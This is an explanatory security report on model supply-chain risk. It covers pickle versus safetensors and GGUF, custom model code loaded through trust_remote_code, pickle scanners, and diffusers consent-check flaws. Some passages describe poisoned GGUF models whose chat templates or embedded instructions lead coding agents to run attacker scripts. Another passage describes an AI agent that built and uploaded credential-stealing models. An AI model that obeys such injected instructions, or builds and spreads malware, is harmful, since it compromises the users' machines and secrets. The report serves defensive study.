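# How much non-executable weight formats reduce model supply chain risk

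## What is downloaded with a model and how it can be attacked

A data-only weight format stores a trained machine learning model as numbers and text, with no instructions for the loading program to run. The numbers are the model's weights, the values it learned in training, stored in arrays called tensors. The older practice was to save weights with pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file is a small program that runs when someone loads it, so weights downloaded from a stranger could carry malware. Hugging Face, which runs a large site for sharing models, designed the safetensors format to replace pickle and, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, contributed it to the Linux Foundation in March 2026. GGUF, the other common data-only format, comes from the developers of ggml, a library for running models on ordinary computers.

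Suppose a user finds a chat model from an unfamiliar account on Hugging Face, a hub where anyone can publish and download models. The weights are in safetensors, and the user has read that opening such a file cannot run the publisher's code. The remaining risks depend on which other files are downloaded with the weights and what the user's software does with each of them.

### The parts of a model repository

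The publisher uploads a folder called the model repository. Weights alone do not make a working model, because something has to specify which calculations to perform with them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes self-contained formats, which hold everything a program needs to restore a model, from formats that hold only weights or only settings and rely on a model definition from elsewhere. By that definition, safetensors is not self-contained, so the rest of the repository has to supply what is missing.

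| Part | Usual location | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | `model.safetensors`, or several such files and an index for a large model | The learned numbers |
| Configuration file | `config.json` | The name of the architecture and its settings, such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size |
| Custom model code (optional) | Python files, often with names that begin `modeling_`, `configuration_` or `tokenization_` | An architecture that the user's software does not already contain |
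| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json` and `tokenizer_config.json` | The vocabulary and rules for turning text into integer codes and back |
| Chat template | Inside or beside the tokenizer's configuration | A short script that assembles a conversation into the exact text the model receives |

Hugging Face also describes a `generation_config.json`, which holds text generation settings, such as how much randomness to allow. Custom model code exists because researchers develop new designs before the libraries support them. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, give the example of a team that invents a new positional encoding, the part of a model that represents word order. The team has to ship the Python code with the weights, or every user would have to rewrite the architecture by hand.

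### One ordinary load, from download to first reply

The loader is the library code that reads a repository and builds a working model from it. vLLM is a program for serving language models, and its document *Integration with Hugging Face* traces this process using Alibaba's Qwen2-7B as the example.

vLLM first reads the model's configuration file, `config.json`. If the user gives a local folder, vLLM reads the file there. If they give the name of a model on the hub, vLLM checks the local cache of earlier downloads and fetches the file from the hub only if it is missing. vLLM then uses the `model_type` field to decide which configuration class, or settings object, to create. For a type that vLLM does not handle itself, it uses Transformers, Hugging Face's model library. If Transformers does not support the type either, it uses the file's `auto_map` field, which gives the location of a Python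 module inside the repository.

Custom model code runs at this point, but only if the user has switched on `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default. The loader imports the code as a Python module, and importing a module executes it. The publisher's code has therefore already run by the time the loader gets to the weights, whatever format they are in.

Next, vLLM reads the `architectures` field and looks up the name in its own registry. For Qwen2-7B the field contains `Qwen2ForCausalLM`, which matches a class in vLLM's code, so an ordinary load of this model needs no Python from the publisher. The class uses the configuration to initialize the model.

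The loader also needs the tokenizer and the weights. vLLM looks for safetensors files first and, if the repository has none, falls back to PyTorch's older `.bin` files, which are pickles. A user who relies on the safer format therefore has to check that the repository contains it. Transformers has the same preference. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the library creates the model with random weights and then loads the downloaded ones into it.

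Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model continues a sequence of codes and has no separate input that identifies who is speaking. The chat template therefore takes the list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant, and writes them out as one text with markers between the turns. The tokenizer converts this text into codes, the model generates more codes, and the tokenizer converts those back into words. Hugging Face compares two models that share a Mistral-7B base but expect different markers, and warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. Users therefore seldom write their own template. They normally use the publisher's, which comes with the weights and handles every message in the conversation.

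### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) describes pickles as compiled programs that run in their own virtual machine. When Python saves an object, it writes a series of instructions for rebuilding it, and when it opens the file, it carries them out in order. Most of these instructions are harmless, such as those that place a number or a piece of text on a stack. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* identifies the dangerous ones as `GLOBAL` and `STACK_GLOBAL`, which import a function or class by name, and `REDUCE`, which calls it with arguments from the stack. Pickle needs them because rebuilding a complicated object often means calling the function that makes it. But Python's *pickle* documentation warns that, by default, the reader will import any function named in the file. Although a pickle can hold only a function's name, not its body, this hardly limits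 an attacker, because Python comes with functions that run system commands and one, `exec`, that runs any text as Python code. An attacker can put a few instructions in front of a genuine set of weights, and the victim still gets a working model. PyTorch now offers a restricted reader, `weights_only=True`, which Digregorio and colleagues describe as accepting only tensors and simple types.

A safetensors file contains no instructions to execute. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes the layout. The first 8 bytes give the length of the header, which follows in JSON, a plain text format for structured data. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and the positions where its bytes begin and end. A 1 × 16 × 256 tensor of 16-bit numbers, for example, has 4,096 entries of 2 bytes each, so its two positions must be 8,192 bytes apart. The header may also include free-form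 notes, but only as text. Everything after the header is raw data, which may not contain gaps. This rule is meant to prevent files that are also valid in another format. The library limits the header to 100 MB so that a malicious file cannot exhaust memory with an enormous header. The library does not check tensor values, so it will load numbers that someone has tuned to make the model misbehave.

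GGUF shares the basic plan but puts much more into the file. According to ggml's *gguf.md*, the format's specification, a file opens with the four letters GGUF, a version number, and counts of the tensors and metadata entries. The metadata follows as a list of named values, each with a declared type such as integer, text or array. A directory then lists each tensor's name, dimensions, number type and position, and the tensor data comes after some padding. Many of the number types are for quantisation, which rounds weights to fewer bits so that a model fits on smaller hardware.

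A GGUF file's metadata holds the architecture's name and settings, the tokenizer's vocabulary and usually the chat template. A safetensors repository keeps these in several files, whereas GGUF puts them in one file with the weights, so anyone who replaces that file replaces everything at once. The format has no place for custom model code. The file gives only the architecture's name, such as `llama`, and the program that runs the model must already contain the implementation. The specification mentions storing the computation itself as a possible future extension. GGUF contains no program for the loader to run, but this is a by-product of a design for easy distribution. The specification's stated aims do not include safety and are mostly about convenience, such as using a single file, loading quickly and leaving room for new fields.

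### Where an attacker gets in

Siddiq and colleagues describe several ways an attacker could use a hub account, their own or stolen, to get a bad model to a victim. Their scenarios focus on custom model code, but the same access also lets an attacker change a configuration file, a template or the weights.

The simplest attack is to upload a new malicious model. Hubs are too large for anyone to review by hand. Siddiq and colleagues report that Hugging Face had around 2.1 million models in January 2026, with thousands more arriving daily. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the security company JFrog's findings on a recent case. On 24 November 2026 a new account published a supposed fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.2. Its files were a program for stealing credentials, and its `config.json` used `auto_map` to point the loader at the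 attacker's Python, so the weight format was irrelevant. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a model with no weights at all, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

An altered copy of a known model benefits from the original's reputation, which a new model would lack. The attacker downloads a harmless model, changes something in it and republishes it as an improved or compatible version. Some attackers copy only the name. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports fake copies of Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker; one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. Many people legitimately convert and compress popular models for others to use, so a familiar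 model under an unfamiliar account does not look suspicious.

A hijacked publisher account is harder to obtain but more useful to an attacker, because the changed files appear in the genuine repository, with its download count and any verification badge intact. Siddiq and colleagues point out that users are more willing to enable `trust_remote_code` for a source they trust, so a stolen account also makes that safeguard less effective.

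Even if the publisher uploads clean files, an attacker can tamper with them in a mirror, in a proxy between the hub and the user, or in the cache. vLLM checks the cache before the hub, so it keeps loading a poisoned copy from the cache even if the original is clean. Loading from the cache also creates no network traffic that might reveal the tampering. An attacker who can write to a private cache already has some access to the machine, so cache poisoning is probably a bigger concern when many users share a cache.

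### A hijacked machine or a corrupted model

All these entry points can lead to two kinds of harm. In one, the attacker takes over the machine through arbitrary code execution, which means that the attacker's program runs on the victim's computer with the victim's permissions. The program can read passwords, open a remote connection or mine cryptocurrency. The attack doesn't require a working model, as shown by the fake Qwen2, which contained no neural network.

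In the other, the attacker corrupts the model's output. The software works as its developers intended and no foreign program runs, but the replies serve the attacker's purposes. The model might insert a security hole into the code it writes, or recommend a particular product when a certain phrase comes up. The cause may lie in the weights, the tokenizer or the chat template. Replacing pickle with a data-only format removes one way to attack the machine, but it doesn't prevent corrupted output, because such a format is designed to store the numbers and text that cause it.

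A corrupted reply can lead to a hijacked machine if a person or an AI agent acts on it. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, all of them GGUF. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes how they worked. Two of them, from an account called Mir2k, contained a Windows remote-control program after the last tensor. Software that runs GGUF files never reads that part of the file, so the program did nothing on its own. On 26 November, an update to the chat template made the model begin every reply with a command that, if run, would unpack and start the program. The other three, from a different account, targeted coding agents, which are AI systems that can run commands themselves. These models contained instructions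 for the agent to download and run a script whenever a user typed "What is".

Opening the file did not run the attacker's code in either campaign. A person had to paste the command into a terminal, or an agent with terminal access had to run it. This is a reason to doubt the word "victims" in Düzgün's title, which is based on 2,428 downloads. Of those, 1,946 were of the Mir2k models, and anyone who downloaded them before 26 November received the hidden program without the template that triggers it. Someone using a chat window can ignore the poisoned reply as an odd line of text, but an agent with permission to run commands may act on it before anyone has read it.

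## What a data-only weight file guarantees

A correct program that reads a data-only weight file never calls a function that the file's author chose. The author supplies only text and numbers, and the program's developers have already decided how to process them.

PyTorch makes the stronger claim that loading a safetensors file "cannot run arbitrary code on your machine". That is true as long as the reading program has no bug that lets crafted data take control of it, and the loader reads this file rather than a pickle stored beside it. The guarantee does not cover the weight values or any other file in the repository.

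Storing a model as data does not by itself provide this protection. Keras, a library for building neural networks, saves a whole model in an archive whose JSON file describes the layers. One kind, the Lambda layer, can contain compiled Python code, which Keras's "safe mode", on by default, is meant to block. Digregorio and colleagues tested tools that use whole-model files and come with security claims, and found six previously unknown flaws, some in Keras's safe mode, that each allowed arbitrary code execution. TensorFlow's SavedModel format also records a model as data, but the operations it can record allow arbitrary code execution by design.

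A program that rebuilds a whole model from a file's description has to find and call the code that the description refers to, so the file's author has some influence over what runs. Safetensors avoids this by storing only tensors and leaving the architecture to other files. A survey of practitioners by the same researchers found that security terms in documentation made users feel safer than the tools warranted, so it matters which kind of file a safety claim refers to.

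### The 2023 audit of safetensors

In March 2023 EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, hired the security company Trail of Bits to review Hugging Face's safetensors library. Two consultants spent a week on the review. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, reported ten findings, of which none were high severity, three were medium, three low, three informational and one undetermined.

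The finding the auditors stressed most was that anyone could add data to the end of a safetensors file and it would still load. The library checked that the tensors followed one another without gaps, but not that the last tensor ended where the file did. If the added data was a Keras model, some programs would treat the file as safetensors and others as Keras, so they would load different models from the same file. To demonstrate the problem, the auditors made their own report a PDF that also opens as a ZIP archive of sample files. Hugging Face then changed the library to reject any file with data after the last tensor. The program in the Mir2k files was also hidden after the last tensor, but those were GGUF files, which this change did not affect.

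The same missing check let a header point beyond the end of the file. This only caused a crash, because the library is written in Rust, which checks such accesses at runtime. The auditors rated the library's memory safety as strong but its arithmetic and handling of input data as weak. They reported no way for a crafted safetensors file to run code through the reader itself. The one finding about arbitrary code execution in Hugging Face's own code concerned the script for converting PyTorch files to safetensors, because the script opened the original pickle without restrictions.

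By late April, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings, though not always by changing how the library worked. It added a warning and a confirmation prompt to the conversion script, and documented that the library does not check tensors for infinities or invalid numbers. It withdrew its fix for the tenth finding, which concerned tensors of size zero, because PyTorch produces such tensors and the fix broke compatibility. The auditors also wanted a future version to replace the JSON header, since different programs can interpret the same JSON differently, but PyTorch's description of the format still includes a JSON header.

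*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that neither safetensors nor GGUF was known to have dangerous operations. That is a judgement about the formats' design, and programs that read them can still have bugs. The ggml library is written in C and C++, where a missing check can corrupt memory, and in 2024 researchers reported several such flaws in its GGUF reader. A metadata field in a safetensors file has also led to code execution in software that used the field.

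### Restricted pickle loading

PyTorch's `weights_only=True` setting keeps the pickle format and limits which functions a file can call. The restricted reader still carries out the file's instructions, but it stops if one tries to import a function that isn't on a short approved list. An attacker can still choose which functions to call, but only from that list. PyTorch introduced the setting in version 1.13, in 2022, and made it the default in version 2.6.

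The protection depends on both the list and the code that reads the file. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) records a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that let a crafted model run commands even with `weights_only=True`. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, noted in the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* that PyTorch's documentation treated the setting as safe, so people relied on it to avoid this problem. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw. In the affected versions, the setting was off by default, which left users open to ordinary pickle attacks, and the flaw also exposed those who had deliberately turned it on.

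Zhou found a second flaw, which became public in January 2026. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, the restricted reader applied instructions for filling a dictionary to objects that were not dictionaries. It also failed to check that a file's declared element count matched its data. A crafted file could use these errors to corrupt memory and potentially run code. PyTorch fixed them in version 2.10.0. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reproduced in GCVE (2026), recorded no known attacks as of 30 January.

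The missing size check closely resembles the one in safetensors that only caused a crash. Code that reads a data-only format can still contain such mistakes, but it has far less to get wrong because it doesn't carry out instructions from the file. The consequences of a mistake also depend heavily on the programming language the code is written in.

Restriction also prevents some popular models from loading. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular Hugging Face repositories whose only weights were pickles. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one file needed a function that the restricted reader does not allow. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. The language library flair has this problem with its models, so its developers turned the restriction off in flair's loading code. Flair therefore loads pickles without restriction, whatever PyTorch's default is.

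PickleBall, the defence that Kellas and colleagues propose, replaces the fixed list with one for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which classes and functions its models need, and allows only those during loading. If a file imports anything else, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder that raises an error only if something tries to use it. This lets a model load even if it mentions an unapproved function that it never needs. The researchers compared PickleBall with the restricted reader and two scanners on 336 models.

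| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught, of 84 | Harmless models blocked or flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `weights_only=True` | Fixed list of allowed functions | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | List derived from each library's code | 84 | 51 |
| ModelScan | Search for functions known to be dangerous | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Trial load, with a watch for suspicious activity | 44 | 0 |

The comparison probably overstates how well the scanners perform, because 82 of the 84 malicious models came from collections that earlier scanners had found. An attacker might still do harm by combining functions that PickleBall allows, although the researchers knew of no attack that did so.

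### Scanning pickles for suspicious imports

A typical pickle scanner reads a file without running it, lists the functions the file imports and compares them with lists of safe or dangerous ones. Hugging Face runs its own scanner, picklescan, on uploaded models and also displays scan results from outside companies, according to its *Hub documentation*. A scan produces a warning but doesn't change the file, so a user who ignores or never sees the warning gets no protection from it.

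A function's name is poor evidence of what a file will do with it. Python's `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name, appears in attacks but also in ordinary YOLO image-recognition models. JFrog (2025) reviewed every Hugging Face model that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and judged more than 96% to be false alarms. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it had an interest in that result, but independent researchers have since found the same problem. JFrog also found a model that Hugging Face showed as safe but that used a harmless-looking function from the Transformers library to download and load a second, malicious model.

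Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, tested three scanners on models they had taken from popular repositories and checked by hand. PickleScan flagged 177 of the 697 harmless models it managed to scan. Fickling, which by default accepts only a few of Python's built-in functions, flagged 99.6%. All three failed to scan seven malicious files whose packaging hid the pickle from scanners but not from the software that loads models.

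The researchers also devised an attack that exploits a table Python uses to abbreviate function names in pickles. The malicious file first changes an entry in the table and then uses the abbreviation, so it never imports the dangerous function by name. ModelScan read the files but missed the attack. PickleScan flagged the table but could not identify the attacker's target function.

DITTO detects malicious pickle files by tracing their steps without running the risky ones, then using a language model to check whether the steps are consistent with normal loading. In a test on 1,051 models, it caught all 92 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the rest. However, the team that developed DITTO also assembled the test set, and attackers have not yet had time to adapt. A data-only file doesn't need this check because it has no function calls to interpret.

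### How many malicious pickles there are

Published counts range from dozens to hundreds of thousands because they measure different things. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories. It found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, or about seven issues per flagged model. The company flags the ability to run code "regardless of intent", and its scanner covers several formats besides pickle. The 51,700 figure is therefore a count of models that could run code when someone loads or uses them, whether or not they carry an attack.

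The public database of these findings labels models safe, unsafe or suspicious, and users can dispute a label, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats*. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) took 16,977 flagged models from the same database in January 2026. That is a third of the earlier figure, even though the hub had grown since then. The counts probably differ because they included different labels, and the difference is another reason not to treat either as a count of malware.

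Researchers who look for harmful behaviour find far less of it. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a tool called ModelShield that loads and runs each model in a separate process and records its system calls. They tested 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. ModelShield identified 41 as malicious, all from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the 105,000 models tested from that hub. Fickling, a tool made for pickles, detected 80% of the 41, so most of them were probably pickles.

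Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One gave the attacker remote control of the victim's machine and had been online for three days, with 108 downloads, when they detected it. Many of the others may have been tests or demonstrations. The count could also be too low, since ModelShield misses payloads that do not run during the test. Ali and Case also cite an earlier search by a system called MalHug, which found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000.

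Malicious pickles seem to be even rarer among popular models. Qin and colleagues inspected 706 pickles from repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month, including all 21 that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and found nothing malicious. So for a well-known model from its original publisher, a data-only format mainly protects users if someone hijacks the publisher's account. People who try new models from unfamiliar accounts benefit more immediately.

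Warnings do not reliably keep flagged models out of use. Nguyen and colleagues found references to 3,757 of their 16,977 models, or 22.1%, in code on GitHub, across 5,040 projects. The most common was one of Hugging Face's own test models, and many of the rest are probably harmless. More tellingly, the recurring loading patterns that the researchers extracted from the code included no checks on a model's origin and no attempt to make it safe. Developers relied on the loading library's defaults, and some switched off its safeguards.

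### How much pickle remains in use

Kellas and colleagues tracked Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. By March 2025 there were 16,661 of them, and 44.9% contained a pickle. They put the pickle-only share at 21%, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded models. Pickle-only repositories had more than 400 million downloads a month, and those with both pickle and safetensors had 1.70 billion. Download counts for repositories with both formats don't show which file the user's software opened, so the 1.70 billion is not a count of pickle loads.

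Pickles were much rarer in a survey of newer models. Qin and colleagues applied a similar popularity threshold to 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickles in 929 of them, or 9.3%. The two surveys are not directly comparable, since the earlier one included old models and identified formats by file extension alone, while the later one also checked many of the files. But the gap is large enough to suggest that most publishers of popular new models have stopped using pickle, and that much of the remaining use is in older models. There are prominent exceptions, including a pickle from OpenAI, the most popular in the newer group, in a repository with 7.2 million downloads a month.

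Old pickle files stay in repositories because developers seldom delete the original after converting a model. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,032 repositories that predated safetensors and were still active in 2024. Of those that used Hugging Face's conversion tool, 98.7% kept their PyTorch files.

Merged proposals from the tool also accounted for 95.7% of the commits that added safetensors files. Anyone can ask the tool to convert a public model, and it then sends the owner a pull request, which the owner can accept or ignore. Across the hub, 83.5% of these requests were still open, which left the owners' published versions as they were. Some owners worried that the converted file might not work properly. One developer who favoured safetensors said the attraction was faster loading more than safety.

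### When a repository has both formats

When a repository has both safetensors and pickle weights, vLLM and Transformers load the safetensors by default and never open the pickle, so the guarantee holds for the weights.

If a repository has no safetensors file, vLLM falls back to the pickle and the user's command works just as before, so a successful load doesn't prove that the weights came from a data-only file. Someone who gains control of a repository can exploit this by deleting the safetensors file and replacing the pickle with a malicious one. Users can prevent the fallback by setting `use_safetensors=True` in Transformers or `load_format` to `safetensors` in vLLM, which makes the load fail if the repository has no safetensors file.

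If the fallback loads a pickle, PyTorch 2.6 and later use the restricted reader by default, and it should reject an ordinary attack. An older version of PyTorch, or a library that turns the restriction off, as flair does, may run the attacker's code.

A repository can also contain pickles that are not weights. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with a pickle of their training settings. Software that only runs the model doesn't need to open that file, so the file adds to the surveys' totals but not much to the risk. MeloTTS, a speech library, poses a more serious risk because it opens another pickle after the model has loaded, while producing output. Checking the format of the main weights would not reveal this.

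Finally, the safetensors and `.bin` files in a repository may not hold the same model. Casey and colleagues collected one complaint about a converted file that behaved like the original model instead of the refined version it should have contained. Nothing in the repository forces the two files to match, so a team could test the safetensors file, deploy the model with an older tool that reads the `.bin` file, and run weights it never tested.

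## Custom model code shipped beside the weights

A safetensors file contains a model's weights but not the program needed to use them. Hugging Face calls a model's design its architecture, and one set of weights for that design a checkpoint. For example, BERT, an early language model, is an architecture, and `bert-base-uncased` is one of its checkpoints.

The loading library already includes the model code for well-established architectures, and its maintainers are responsible for that code. If the architecture is new, the user may have to run Python code from the same unknown publisher who supplied the weights, even if the weights are in a safe format.

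### From `auto_map` to running code

Hugging Face's *Sharing custom models* shows publishers how to ship their own model code with the weights, using ResNet, a design for recognising images, as the example. The publisher writes one Python class for the settings, such as the number of layers in each stage, and another that builds the network from them. The network class has a `forward` method, which runs the calculation whenever the model receives an input. Uploading the model copies the Python files into the repository, next to the weights and `config.json`.

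Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* explains that Transformers has general-purpose classes that select the right architecture for the model a user requests. The `auto_map` entry in `config.json` extends this to custom code by pairing a general-purpose class with a file and class from the publisher. In DeepSeek-R1's repository, for example, the settings class is `DeepseekV3Config`, in `configuration_deepseek.py`. A user can load the model with this code by adding `trust_remote_code=True` to the ordinary loading command, without knowing the file or class names.

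If the loader needs custom code and the setting is off, loading stops with an error. If it is on, the code runs with all of the user's permissions. The setting can't allow the code to define layers while blocking it from reading files or opening network connections. A malicious publisher could also have the code wait until the model was in use instead of acting on import, because the `forward` method runs on every later input.

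The weight format does not affect whether custom model code runs, and that code can load a pickle file itself. Setting `use_safetensors=True` would not prevent this, because it applies only to weights that the library loads. Some loaders have had flaws that let a configuration value trigger code by itself, but `auto_map` is a documented feature working as intended.

### How many repositories contain custom code

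Siddiq and colleagues listed the files in every model repository on five hubs. They counted a repository if it was tagged `custom_code` or contained a Python file with a name that loaders look for, such as `hubconf.py` or anything beginning `modeling_`. They counted everything on OpenMMLab, a collection of computer vision models, because it has its own loading library. They also checked each hub's documentation and public code for the safeguards it had as of October 2025.

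| Hub | Repositories with custom code | Checks on uploads | Warnings about custom code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 of 2,107,935 (1.74%) | Automated scan of every upload | Banners, and scan results beside files |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 of 192,556 (3.20%) | None documented | None documented |
| ModelScope | 3,193 of 68,736 (4.65%) | None documented | Only after download |
| OpenMMLab | 16 of 16 | Maintainers review each contribution | None documented |
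| PyTorch Hub | 26 of 26 | None documented | Prompt before loading |

None of the five hubs fully isolates custom code while a model loads. Hugging Face has the most safeguards, but the example commands on its model pages, which people tend to copy, carry no warning about `trust_remote_code`. Its "verified" badge confirms an organisation's identity, not that anyone has audited the code.

Only a small share of Hugging Face repositories contain custom code, but the absolute number is large and has probably grown. If that share has held, about 57,000 of the 3.27 million repositories that Düzgün scanned in November 2026 would contain custom code. Some won't need it, because Transformers may have since added the architecture, or because the Python files are leftovers. But DeepSeek-R1 counts the same as an abandoned student project in this total, so it probably understates how often users have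 to decide whether to trust a publisher's code.

New custom-code repositories on Hugging Face rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues link the peaks to major releases, such as DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Llama 4 and Qwen 3 in April. Their evidence is mostly the timing, but the explanation is plausible because a popular release attracts many fine-tunes and conversions, each of which can include the original's Python files.

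### What code scanners found

Many of the Python files in a repository never run when a model loads, so Siddiq and colleagues started from the files that loaders import and traced which functions and modules those files could reach. They found that 67,009 of 128,487 Python files (52%) could run during loading. The trace may have missed some files because Python programs can decide what to import while running.

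The researchers then ran three static analysers, Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, which examine code without executing it. These tools look for "security smells", patterns that often accompany weaknesses, such as the use of MD5, an outdated method of fingerprinting data. A smell is a reason to look at the code more closely, but it may not be exploitable and is not evidence that the author meant harm.

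Among the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, Bandit flagged 7.7%, CodeQL 5.2% and Semgrep 4.6%. Most of the alerts were trivial. About 78% of Bandit's were for `assert`, a statement that stops the program if an assumption is false. More than 98% of CodeQL's were for timing attacks, in which someone works out a secret from how long a comparison takes. Such attacks are a reasonable concern for a login page but an unusual one for a neural network. CodeQL likely raised these alerts because model code has many variables called `token`, which means a piece of text there but often a secret key in web software. Semgrep's most common alert was for using NumPy, a standard numerical library, inside PyTorch code.

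A minority of the alerts matter more. Semgrep raised 1,557 about PyTorch functions that use pickle, so some publishers' code may bring back the risk that safetensors removed. It also found 494 uses of `eval`, which runs text as code. Another 3,803 alerts, from Bandit, concerned code that downloads more files from Hugging Face without specifying a version, so whoever controls the repository hosting those files can change what the code loads.

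Even these smells are mainly signs of carelessness. A malicious publisher does not need `eval`, because a user who enables `trust_remote_code` has already agreed to run whatever the publisher wrote. The danger is that someone else, such as a person who can send text to the model, may exploit a smell in an honest publisher's code.

Siddiq and colleagues searched for malware with YARA, a tool that checks files for known patterns, using 7,657 rules. It flagged 7% of the custom-code repositories on Hugging Face. But 82.5% of the matches were for a rule that identifies a file format for 3D drawings, and another 8.4% were for traces of VirtualBox or QEMU, which run virtual machines. Malware sometimes checks for a virtual machine so that it can hide from analysts, but ordinary software may mention these programs too. The researchers describe such matches as unconfirmed in their results but as malicious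 code in their conclusion. The more cautious description is correct, so the study found no confirmed attack in about 46,000 repositories.

Some malicious code may still have gone undetected. YARA recognises only patterns that someone has already written a rule for, and a program that reads passwords and sends them to a website can consist entirely of ordinary commands. The researchers also tried four scanners for uploaded models, including PickleScan and ModelScan, and found nothing in the code that could run during loading. Those tools mainly inspect saved model files such as pickles, so a clean result is weak evidence that the accompanying Python files are safe.

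### Malicious models built by an AI agent

The campaign that JFrog reported in November 2026 used custom model code to attack. According to ThreatRoundup, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the models. The agent was part of ARTEX, a cyberattack system, and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

The first model, `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, tried to run the attacker's code in three ways. Its `auto_map` entry pointed to the attacker's Python files, two pickle files contained the same program, and its chat template tried to break out of the software that processes it. The custom code needed the user's consent, PyTorch 2.6 and later would have rejected the pickles by default, and Transformers runs templates in a restricted environment that would have stopped the breakout. Someone who loaded the model in Transformers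 with current software and default settings was therefore safe from all three.

If the program did run, it collected passwords and keys from the machine's settings, along with any access token for Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of servers. It then uploaded them to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. A company that watches for connections to unfamiliar addresses could easily miss this, since a server that loads models is expected to contact Hugging Face.

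Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The program worked and sent the agent's secrets to Hugging Face, including an OpenAI key, a database password and a list of its tasks. JFrog learned from these that the agent was also running a phishing server.

The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a tokenizer loader would handle them. It next published `mistral-7b-utterance`, the model without any weights. The attack relied on custom code, and the repository contained no pickle for a pickle scanner to detect. This version looked for storage folders and database settings that seem to belong to one model-serving platform, so the attacker may have had a specific target.

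The consent setting may partly explain the lack of known victims, but Hugging Face also disabled the repositories so quickly that few people had a chance to load them. The details came to light because the attacker made the unusual mistake of exposing their own keys. A more careful attacker could use the same method without doing so, and a new account costs almost nothing.

### When the consent check misses the code

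The consent setting works only if the loader recognises custom code before importing it. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, sometimes imported custom code without recognising it. Zaban and Shani (2026) investigated these flaws for the security company Zafran and describe them in *FaceHugger*.

A diffusers model has several components, such as a tokenizer and a part that turns numbers into pixels, and a "pipeline" that coordinates them. Most pipelines are in the library, but a repository can supply its own. Until version 0.38.0, diffusers loaded a repository in two stages. The first stage read the configuration file to check whether the repository used custom code, and stopped if it did and the user had not consented. This stage also downloaded the files. The second stage read the configuration again from the downloaded copy, chose a pipeline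 file, and imported it. Only the first stage checked for consent, so any custom code that it missed but the second stage found would run without permission.

The simplest way to exploit this, CVE-2026-44827, worked when a user loaded a model without naming a custom pipeline, as most users do. Python represents the missing name as `None`. The second stage mistakenly converted that value to text, added `.py` and looked for a file called `None.py`. The first stage did not convert the value, so it did not detect the file. Zaban and Shani showed that the file could run code and still return a working pipeline, so the only visible sign was the file itself.

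CVE-2026-45804 is a race condition in Diffusers. The library fetched the configuration file in one request and the rest of the repository in another, taking the latest version each time. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could pass the check with a harmless configuration and then deliver one that pointed to malicious code. In Zaban and Shani's tests, the gap lasted about 0.3 seconds.

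A 0.3-second window is too short to hit a chosen victim reliably, but an attacker could use it to reach some of the users of a popular repository. If a repository gets 10,000 fresh downloads a day, spread evenly, one switch to the malicious version would catch an average of 10,000 × 0.3 ÷ 86,400, or about 0.035 downloads. Repeating the switch every hour would catch a little under one download a day on average. The attacker would need control of the repository and would have to reverse each change quickly, because anyone who started a download while the malicious version was up would get the usual error about custom code. Users with all the files in their cache would not be at risk, since diffusers would skip the second request.

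The third entry, CVE-2026-44513, covers three variants that a GitHub user called Vancir reported:

- If a user took the model from one repository and the pipeline from another, diffusers looked for the pipeline file in the first repository's file list, did not find it, and concluded that there was no custom code.
- If the model was in a local folder and the pipeline was on the hub, diffusers skipped the download stage for the model and the consent check with it.
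- If a local folder's configuration named a custom component, such as a replacement for one part of the network, diffusers ran that component's code without asking.

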